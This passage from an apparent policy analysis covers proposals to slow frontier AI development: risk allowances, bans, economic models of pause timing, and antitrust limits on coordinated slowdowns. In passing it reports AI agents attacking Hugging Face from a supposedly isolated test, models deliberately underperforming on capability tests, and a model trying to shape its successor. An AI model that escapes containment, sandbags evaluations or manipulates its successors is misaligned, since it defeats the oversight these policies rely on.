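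OpenAI's proposal does not specify a first limit, who would verify compliance, or what the penalty would be for breaking a limit, and it gives governments no particular role. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, but unenforced standards would leave it nearly as uncertain. Amodei's fifth principle could supply an enforcer, and he has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, so the two proposals are more compatible than the companies' rivalry might suggest.

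### A monthly allowance of risk

AI Futures' preferred system would limit danger directly, because time, computing power and capability are all stand-ins for it. Several outside assessors, with access like an employee's, would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period will lead to an irreversible takeover by AI. Officials would take a weighted average of the estimates, with each assessor's weight staying the same from company to company. A company whose average was above the limit would have to slow down or work more safely. For example, it could withdraw a model caught trying to shape its successor, or switch to a design ten times less efficient but easier to control. A company that could show its work was safe could go faster.

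AI Futures illustrates the limit with a takeoff period, the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of takeover. Regulation lowers the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says this is roughly 1% a month for each of three frontier companies.

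The hazard formula gives the same figure. A total risk of 40% corresponds to an accumulated hazard of −ln(1 − 0.40), or 0.511. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months, and

0.511 / 54 = 0.0095, or about 1% a month each.

But the period lasts 18 months at full speed, and a slowdown would lengthen it, so the same total would have to cover more months. Thirty months, a year longer, is a natural case to try because AI Futures thinks the United States could slow down alone for at most a year or so before China caught up.

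| Length of takeoff period | Monthly allowance per company for a 40% total | Total risk if each company uses 1% every month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.95% | 42% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 60% |
| 36 months | 0.47% | 66% |
| 60 months | 0.28% | 84% |

If the limit stayed at 1% and companies used all of it, the total risk would return to 75% after 46 months. The catastrophe would then be as likely as before, even though every company had obeyed the law and slowed down. To avoid this, officials would have to cap the total risk for the whole period and subtract each month's risk from it. AI Futures expects the monthly limit to vary, since the early stages are probably less dangerous than the later ones, but this would only divide the same total differently.

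The allowance also depends on the number of companies. Over 18 months, six companies would get 0.47% each, while a single company could have 2.8%. Officials who found the limit too hard to meet might be tempted to reduce the number of companies, which would increase the danger of unchecked power.

All the inputs, including the 75%, the 40% and the 18 months, are judgements rather than measurements. AI Futures offers them only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. It also concedes that 1% a month is an enormous risk. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is nearly 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. Even so, AI Futures thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to stay below the limit.

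### A permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in response to Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

A ban that everyone obeyed would stop the hazard from accumulating, which a speed limit alone can't do. But inspectors can't wait to see whether people can control a system, because by then the banned system would already exist. They would need a limit based on something they can measure before or during training, such as computing power or perplexity, so a ban has the same measurement problems as OpenAI's tiers. A ban would also permanently give up any good such systems might do, and an American law would not bind developers in other countries.

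Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei should say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, since only the argument about authoritarian states concerns rivals. OpenAI comes closer to Casar's position than one might expect, because it says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control. Unlike a ban, though, that promise lets OpenAI judge when control is at risk.

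### Objections and replies

Slowing development by a fixed proportion adds most of the extra time early, when it is least useful, a criticism AI Futures makes of its own computing shares. Late in the takeoff period, haste is more dangerous and researchers have stronger AI to help them with safety, so an extra month then could do more good than several months now. In favor of starting early, the group argues that inspectors need practice, and that a government that plans to wait for the right moment may change its mind, or still be arguing about whether the moment has come when something more dangerous arrives. Everyone on the team supports a moderate trial now, but they disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown should begin before AI can fully automate coding. The waiting period is less open to the criticism about timing because it restrains companies most when progress is fast.

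Companies can also game whatever officials measure. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has written one safety document to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own, and he doubts anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't manipulate. A company could also train a model to do badly on tests of its research ability. AI Futures thinks auditors could detect this by training the model a little more on research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. Using several measures would also help, since few tricks would work on all of them.

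Nearly all these checks depend on auditors who can see what happens inside a company. Mowshowitz reports that the developers are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If that continues, a law could set precise limits that nobody can verify. One of the better arguments for a law over a voluntary commitment is that Congress could make access compulsory.

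Government officials could also abuse their power over AI companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure, the regulator, and does nothing to keep officials in line. This is unfair to Amodei's June essay, which called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. AI Futures accepts that risk ratings are especially easy to abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A hostile administration could rate a company as dangerous for criticising the president. A rule that every company must devote 70% of its computing power to customers gives officials less room for favouritism, and bribery is easier to expose when the law sets a number. A cautious legislature might therefore start with this cruder rule, even though a well-run system of risk ratings would do more good.

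David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks the company's leaders are sincere, but a company's leaders may sincerely believe in rules that benefit it. A waiting period would be an odd way for a leading company to protect itself, since it restrains whoever has the strongest new model and gives the others time to catch up. Licensed audits and frequent reports deserve more suspicion, because large companies can afford them more easily. Congress can treat Amodei's ideas as evidence from someone who knows the industry and still let others set the thresholds.

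Other critics say that slowing down is not enough. AI Futures' own example partly supports them, since it leaves a 40% chance of takeover, though that is much lower than 75% and removes 63% of the danger by the hazard measure. But a waiting period doesn't require anyone to do safety work. In these proposals, only the 25% share for published safety research directly requires it.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is more hesitant about pacing. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that its benefits outweigh its downsides, partly because governments may regulate badly. They want the United States to prepare now by deciding what level of automated research would be dangerous and developing ways to verify compliance. If AI crossed that threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. They also want each measure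 to be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. Better inspection easily meets that test, but a compulsory slowdown probably doesn't.

### The prospects in Washington

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". AI Futures notes that the government could impose some kinds of pacing without Congress, but that is not an option while the president opposes it.

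The new Congress may be more receptive. Democrats take control in January 2027, and Anthropic was preparing for this when Amodei published his five principles, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). But unless the White House changes its mind, a speed limit would need enough Republican votes to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats don't all want the same thing either, since Casar thinks Amodei's plan is too weak.

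The parts of these proposals most likely to become law would not slow AI development. Trump has already signed a voluntary accord that calls for outside auditors, so a law requiring them would be a smaller step for him than one imposing a waiting period. Trahan's proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act would give officials much of the information they need to enforce a speed limit, but would not impose one.

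States could try to go further. AI Futures thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its proposals, and California has authority over companies based there. But California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have slowed developers far less than a nine-month wait. A federal law that overrode state rules would also prevent states from setting these limits.

The median estimates of AI Futures' team members for when AI will fully automate coding range from 2027 to 2030. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so on the earlier estimates, takeoff would begin while he could still veto any law to slow it down.

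## Economic models of how much a slowdown is worth

The proposals for a speed limit do not settle how slow is slow enough or what the public would lose by waiting. Economists usually model these questions with a single regulator who sets the pace for everyone. This leaves out the race between companies, but it makes the trade-off between lost benefits and lower risk easier to see.

### Waiting to learn and learning by using

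*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models industries that can switch to a more productive technology that may prove harmful. Society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and an industry that has switched may be unable to switch back. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if no harm appears. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A rule that treats every industry alike helps but generally isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

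One of their surprising results is that faster technological growth is a reason to adopt more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. In an invented example, a hospital chain can adopt an AI system now and gain 1 unit of benefit this year, or wait a year until researchers know whether the system is harmful. There is a 20% chance that it is, and adoption can't be reversed. If the harm next year would be 3, the expected harm from adopting early is 0.6, which is less than the gain of 1, so the chain should adopt now. If the system doubles in power over the year, the harm rises to 6 and the expected harm to 1.2, so the chain should wait. The doubling also raises next year's benefits, but if the system is safe the chain gets those either way.

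Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, questions the assumption that danger becomes clear by itself. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. If only use reveals them, people learn nothing about them by waiting, while faster adoption brings the benefits and reveals the harms sooner. The argument is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. In an earlier draft, Gans (2024) adds that uncertainty about the law can itself discourage innovation, citing research that found a 35% fall in patents on medical implants after a potential extension of product liability.

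Gans's argument is persuasive for harms that a society can notice, survive and undo. For example, a school can drop a chatbot that makes its pupils lazy. But the argument is weakest for the catastrophes that motivate a speed limit, because people can't learn from a disaster that kills them.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a middle course in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system at once or must try it on a limited scale, then approves or withdraws the system based on the results. They find that a tax on expected harm is not enough, because developers disagree about the risk and the regulator can't see what each believes. Their approach depends on keeping the trial limited, which can fail. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to be isolated.

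### Why a speed limit can beat a ceiling or a tax

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company scaling up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful and can never be scaled back down. The company learns both by doing, as the scale grows, and by waiting, as time passes. The regulator learns too, but may know less than the company. The company is also more eager than society to go ahead, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

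Their main theorem is that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not expand beyond it.

A policy's worst-case guarantee is the lowest payoff society could get under it, across all the ways the company might learn and all the degrees to which its interests might differ from society's. Suppose one policy yields society 20 if the company learns quickly and −5 if it learns slowly, while another yields 4 and 2. The second has the better guarantee, 2 rather than −5, although it does worse on average if fast and slow learning are equally likely.

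The proof shows that a regulator who caps the company's speed never does worse than one who runs the technology directly. If the company always goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets exactly what it would have under direct control. If the company goes slower, it must have learned something that made it cautious, and society benefits from that caution too because it has more to lose than the company. The regulator can't guarantee a better result than direct control, because the company may have no private knowledge.

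A fixed cap on the technology's scale lets the company expand to the limit immediately, before anyone has learned more about the risks, and the cap doesn't rise when good news arrives. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes a different problem with a tax. Only rare disasters reveal some dangers, so each month without one makes the company slightly more optimistic, just enough to keep paying the tax and expanding when society would rather it stopped. If the tax is proportional to the scale of the research, society's loss in the worst case has no limit. A fixed cap stops the company however optimistic it has become.

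A second theorem, which assumes a finite number of possible scales, states that among the policies with the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit would never give the regulator a reason to abandon it partway. This is a practical advantage because a company may ignore a strict rule if it expects the government to relax it later. Both results also hold if waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

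The guarantee covers ignorance about what the company will learn, but not a mistaken first estimate of the danger, which the model assumes the company and the regulator share. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

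### Growth against survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. In a simple version of the trade-off, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g and carries a yearly hazard δ of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time, after which they are safe but grow no richer. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

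g > δ × v,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly what American regulators assume, and has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000. That is about six times what an average American consumes, so v is about 6.

If growth is 10% a year and the hazard is 1%, the risk is as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption. That is less than they gain, so they should go ahead. As they get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and extra goods matter less. They should stop when v reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain.

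| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

The acceptable risk varies more than sevenfold depending on how much we judge that rich people gain from getting richer, and no study of AI can settle that. At a hazard of 2% a year, the risk would cost 12% of consumption and people should never start, whichever row is right.

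This calculation leaves out safety research, so in it people can become safer only by giving up AI. That makes it a poor guide to a slowdown meant to allow time for such research. Jones considers spending on safety in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The same $10 million valuation implies that an average American should pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

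### When faster growth is safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) that speeding up technological development can lower the total risk of catastrophe, partly because society spends less time in dangerous stages. Suppose a society must pass through a stage with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is 22%. A society that develops twice as fast gets through in 25 years, with a total risk of 12%.

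The rest of the argument is that richer people value their lives more highly relative to extra goods, as in Jones's calculation, so a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard may then rise while dangerous technologies spread and fall once people are rich enough to pay for protection. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

The argument depends on stagnation being dangerous. If the only risk came from each step to a stronger technology, as in the first part of the invented example at the start, speed would not change the total risk. The benefit of speed also disappears if hurrying makes each step much more dangerous, or if governments fail to use the extra wealth to improve safety.

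Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. Wealth may make voters want more protection, but Congress can take several years to act, and the takeoff period may last 18 months. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also treat technology as a single quantity that speeds up or slows down as a whole, whereas pacing would slow AI capability while safety research continued. Someone could therefore accept their case for general economic growth and still want frontier developers to slow down.

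### What people alive today lose by waiting

Jones also considers AI that would help people live longer. In that case, people should accept much more risk, because AI could save lives as well as end them. Nick Bostrom, who helped to build the first race model, develops this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will die fairly soon without a medical revolution. For them, he argues, building superintelligence is like having a dangerous operation for an illness that would otherwise kill them.

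If AI ended ageing and people kept the death rate of healthy young adults, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Someone with 40 years left would therefore gain expected years of life by gambling on such AI, unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 97%.

But that comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it. A slowdown only postpones it. If p is the chance of catastrophe and m is a person's chance of dying in the next month, waiting another month improves that person's prospects as long as p falls by more than

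m × (1 − p).

About 0.06% of the world's people die each month. With p at 50%, an average person should wait if a month of safety work lowers the risk by more than 0.03 percentage points. For a very old person with a 1% chance of dying each month, the threshold is 0.5 percentage points. These figures leave out discounting and changes in quality of life, which Bostrom's fuller models include. So even someone who cares only about people now alive has reason to wait while safety research is making real progress, and anyone who also counts future generations should wait longer.

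For many of the cases he examines, Bostrom advises moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. During the pause, researchers would have the most advanced systems to study. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes safety research in the calculation. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could guarantee both that the monthly hazard never exceeds a ceiling and that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. The limit is 12 months because a foreign rival might need about a year to catch up.

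The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff period with a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. Both figures are assumptions that the paper does not test. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Gan reports using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and then checking its output.

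In the model, a single developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer normally spends 50% of it on making its AI models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Half of the danger builds up over time from running AI models of a given capability, and the other half comes from each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later hazards by the same proportion. At the normal 5% share, a month of research lowers them by 8.3%.

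The ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve that hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Returns to computing power diminish, so devoting all of it to safety makes safety knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast as usual. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

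The takeoff period can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months plus the permitted 12-month delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even spending all 30 months on it would not be enough, and no rule could guarantee both sufficient safety research and a delay of at most 12 months.

In Gan's solution, the developer first spends up to a year on safety research alone, then follows its original schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so following that schedule takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

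| Policy | Safety productivity needed to keep both promises (Gan's assumption = 100%) | Risk at the assumed productivity | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then give safety all the spare computing power | 69% | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then give safety its usual 5% | 108% | 9% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then give safety 40% | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

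If productivity is 69% of the assumed level, the second policy leaves an 8% risk. The 13% loss seems small for such a reduction, but customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. A company with Anthropic's computing bills could hardly survive that without a rescue. The last policy is more realistic, though customers would still lose about half of the services they would have received in the first two years.

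Some results change little with the inputs. The regulator needs the same productivity whether the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion. With a 36-month takeoff period, the lower limit falls from 57% to 50% and the 69% figure falls to 59%. The cost changes more. The second policy then leaves customers without service for 48 months and loses 43% of the five-year value.

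The model also tests Bostrom's preference for a late pause, and the complaint that extra time is least useful early in the takeoff period. A 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety lowers the risk to 15% if it begins at once, and no later start does better. Waiting helps only if stronger AI models make safety research more productive and early knowledge loses its value. If productivity triples over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, it is best to start the pause after about nine months, but this lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%. In Gan's standard case, a pause that starts after about month 17 does more harm than good, because running the latest AI model is already so dangerous by then. Bostrom's advice therefore makes most sense if developers can isolate a finished system, or switch it off, while they study it.

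Rules that fix shares of computing power could also raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because slower development leaves dangerous models running for longer. In that case, Gan's version of the AI Futures computing shares would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, and a 21-month lag on the models used for research would raise it by about 17.

### Who gives up the computing power

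*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same scenario to compare two ways of freeing up computing power for extra safety research: taking it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any new models. Taking it from capability research does, which gives safety knowledge longer to grow but makes customers wait longer for better models.

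In the main comparison, the regulator is allowed to reduce the value of the services customers receive during the takeoff period by 11.5%, equal to about two months of average service. If customers give up the same share throughout, safety research gets 14.8% of computing power instead of 5%, and the risk falls from 75% to 58%. Shifting more of the losses to the early period lowers the risk to 51% for the same total loss. Under this plan, the developer starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and returns to 5% halfway through the capability range. This works better because safety knowledge gained early protects against all later dangers, and customers lose less while the models are still weak. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

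Gan repeats the calculation with other assumptions about the risk at full speed, keeping safety research equally productive.

| Assumed risk at full speed | Risk with early safety spending |
|---|---|
| 75% | 51% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 2.6% |

In every row, the policy removes just under half of the accumulated hazard. The model calculates that proportion, but the level of risk depends on what the reader believed beforehand. The same sacrifice lowers the estimated risk by 2.4 percentage points if the reader starts at 5%, and by about 24 points if the reader starts at 75%.

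The conclusion about whether to take computing power from customers or from capability research is less robust. It depends on how much of the computing power could serve customers after the takeoff period. If the share is above 63.5%, it is better to take from customers, because slowing capability research would delay the day they get that capacity. Below 63.5%, capability research should contribute too. The answer also changes if developers already use more than 64% of their computing power for capability research, because slowing that research then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 62% of its spending on computing power in 2025 went to uses other than paying customers, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. These figures include free users and some safety work, so they don't establish whether capability research passed 64%, but they suggest that the right answer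 may have changed within a year.

With a much larger budget, some of the computing power should come from capability research in either case. If customers may lose 69% of the value of their services during the takeoff period, taking computing power only from them lowers the risk to 30%, while taking it from both customers and capability research lowers it to between 14% and 21%. Jones has also raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

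### How fast safety improves

The value of a slowdown in these models depends mostly on how much danger a month of delay removes. Gan derived the figure of 8.3% from a guess by AI Futures that good regulation could lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and worked out how productive safety research would have to be to produce that reduction. Gan therefore partly assumed the large benefit of a pause.

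Gan's formula for that pause shows what other rates would imply. If safety research lowers all later hazards at a continuous rate r a month, the accumulated hazard is

H = 0.00235 × (1 − exp(−12r)) / r + 1.386 × exp(−12r).

The first term is the danger of running the current model during the pause. The second is the full-speed risk, reduced by what researchers learn. The table keeps the full-speed risk at 75% throughout.

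| Later hazard removed by each month of safety research | Total risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 4% | 58% |
| 8.3% (Gan's assumption) | 40% |
| 15% | 19% |

A short pause at the start reduces the risk as long as each month of it removes more than about 0.17% of the later hazard. If there is also an outside hazard of 1% a month, the required figure rises to about 0.9%. Both figures are low, so a pause can be worthwhile even if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes. But even if each month removed 8.3% of the later hazard, it would take almost four years to bring the total risk down to 5%, unless developers also gave safety far more than its usual share of computing power. That is consistent with Lifland's view that making AI safe needs many years.

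Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, as Gan acknowledges. Amodei's argument that today's models have made such research far more productive is plausible but doesn't provide a rate. The pauses of 2026 don't provide one either, because OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour in tests to several long-running projects.

Better evidence would require running the same outside test on successive models and recording how much safety work went into each. It would also need to show whether a method that works on one model still works on a stronger one. In Gan's first paper, if half of what researchers learn early is lost as models advance, a year of learning first is no longer enough to keep both promises, even at the productivity the paper assumes.

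## The dispute over letting AI companies agree to slow down

If no AI company dares to slow down alone, the obvious remedy is for them to agree to slow down together. But American competition law treats an agreement between rivals to produce less, or to improve more slowly, as one of the most serious violations. An exemption might reduce the pressure to race, but it might also help today's leading companies stay ahead and gain the kind of power that critics fear.

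### Why the law distrusts these agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits and harms to competition, a test called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn them without considering any justification.

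An agreement to limit innovation is suspect because it can be profitable even if nobody cares about safety. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on improving their models, and neither gains customers because the other keeps up. If they agree to stop, each saves $10 billion a year and keeps its customers, who no longer get better models. A judge therefore can't tell from the agreement alone whether the companies want to prevent a catastrophe or cut costs.

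Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might condemn a joint pause as a limit on output. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued to the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but companies can't count on that.

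The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others building similar models pause their work. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and highest if the companies make a formal agreement with each other. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make companies keep to a pause are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

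The ancillary-restraints doctrine lets rivals accept a limit that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. For example, two developers testing each other's models for ways to escape could probably agree not to release those models until the tests end. An agreement to slow all training until society is ready would be much harder to defend, because the slowdown would be the main purpose. The French technology site Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the doctrine protects agreements that prevent catastrophes. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have limited their options by asking for a slowdown instead of shared safety procedures.

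The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later extended to joint production, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government of their venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. The law firm Holland & Knight says the act offers only partial protection for pacing. It suits joint safety research but generally doesn't cover companies' promises to hold back their other research.

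A limit imposed by law is different, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with anyone. Official encouragement doesn't give companies the same protection. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices, and the Supreme Court said that this gave them no immunity. The voluntary White House accord would therefore be a weak defence for companies that used it to agree on a pause. Courts can also impose limits. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards.

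Companies can also slow down in response to each other without any agreement, which the law generally allows. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company holds back because it can see the other doing so, would therefore probably be legal. A private pact might add less than its supporters hope, because courts don't enforce illegal contracts. If one company broke the pact, the others couldn't sue.

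### The carmakers who agreed not to be cleaner

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million (about $1 billion at the time) for their part in a cartel involving diesel cars. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

The cars sprayed a liquid called AdBlue into their exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A bigger tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly between refills. From 2009 to 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes, the distance a car should travel before a refill, and average AdBlue use. Each then knew that the others wouldn't try to clean better than the law required. The Commission held, for the first time, that an agreement to limit technical development was enough by itself to make a cartel. It did not claim that the companies had fixed prices.

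The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardise the filler opening on AdBlue tanks, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop dosing software together. So the case doesn't prevent rivals from working together on safety.

The carmakers' example gives AI companies a reason to set minimum standards rather than maximum ones. If they agreed to test each new model for at least six weeks, a cautious company could still test for twelve, but if they agreed that nobody would test for longer than six, they would be doing what the carmakers did. Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the antitrust division, warns that an agreement not to use certain safety measures could count as fixing quality. A minimum can also become a maximum in practice, because a company that tests for longer than its rivals loses sales.

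It is less clear how the carmakers' case would apply to an agreement to slow AI capabilities. Like the carmakers, AI companies would be limiting technical development, but they would be doing it to make the public safer, while the carmakers' deal made the public less safe. European law allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, so AI companies could argue that theirs qualifies. They would also have to show that no less restrictive agreement would work and that competition would survive.

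### The request for an exemption and the lawsuit

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that he asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption to start work. The request may have grown since then. Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would cover a coordinated slowdown. An exemption for conversations would let engineers compare notes on dangerous behaviour, while an exemption for a slowdown would let executives decide together how quickly their products improve.

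Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, and want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through public statements on the day of the essay, and that customers will get less for their money. They argue in their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for a law.

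A class action this new would normally still be in its early stages at year's end. The public evidence of an agreement looks thin, because executives who praise an essay haven't necessarily promised one another anything, and their companies kept releasing models. The plaintiffs may find more evidence in private records. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

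Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth a tenth less for six months. Their loss is $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion, and each company could be liable for the whole sum. A court would struggle to measure how good a model would have been without the slowdown, but a company's lawyers have to consider this liability whenever its engineers want to talk to a rival's engineers.

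### What the enforcers say

Few officials support an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argued that companies can make safe products without coordinating and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety, according to an analysis published by Mondaq. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican and frequent critic of technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

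Khan and Kanter are right about many ordinary products, whose makers lose customers or lawsuits when something goes wrong. But existing product law is mostly enforced after harm has occurred, which may be useless in a catastrophe. This is a reason to make rules early, but it doesn't show that the companies should write them.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, was more open. On 17 September he said he was considering updating 2014 guidance on how companies can share information about cyberattacks. He also said any frontier developer could meet with him, but none had asked. Updated guidance could reassure companies that want to warn each other about a model's deceptive behavior or a new attack. It would help much less with an agreement on training speed or release dates, because rivals aren't supposed to share those plans.

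Guidance also has less force than an exemption. It indicates what federal enforcers are likely to do, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. A company can get a more specific answer by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials say whether they would challenge a particular plan. This seems a sensible first step because the discussion would then be about a specific document rather than "safety" in general.

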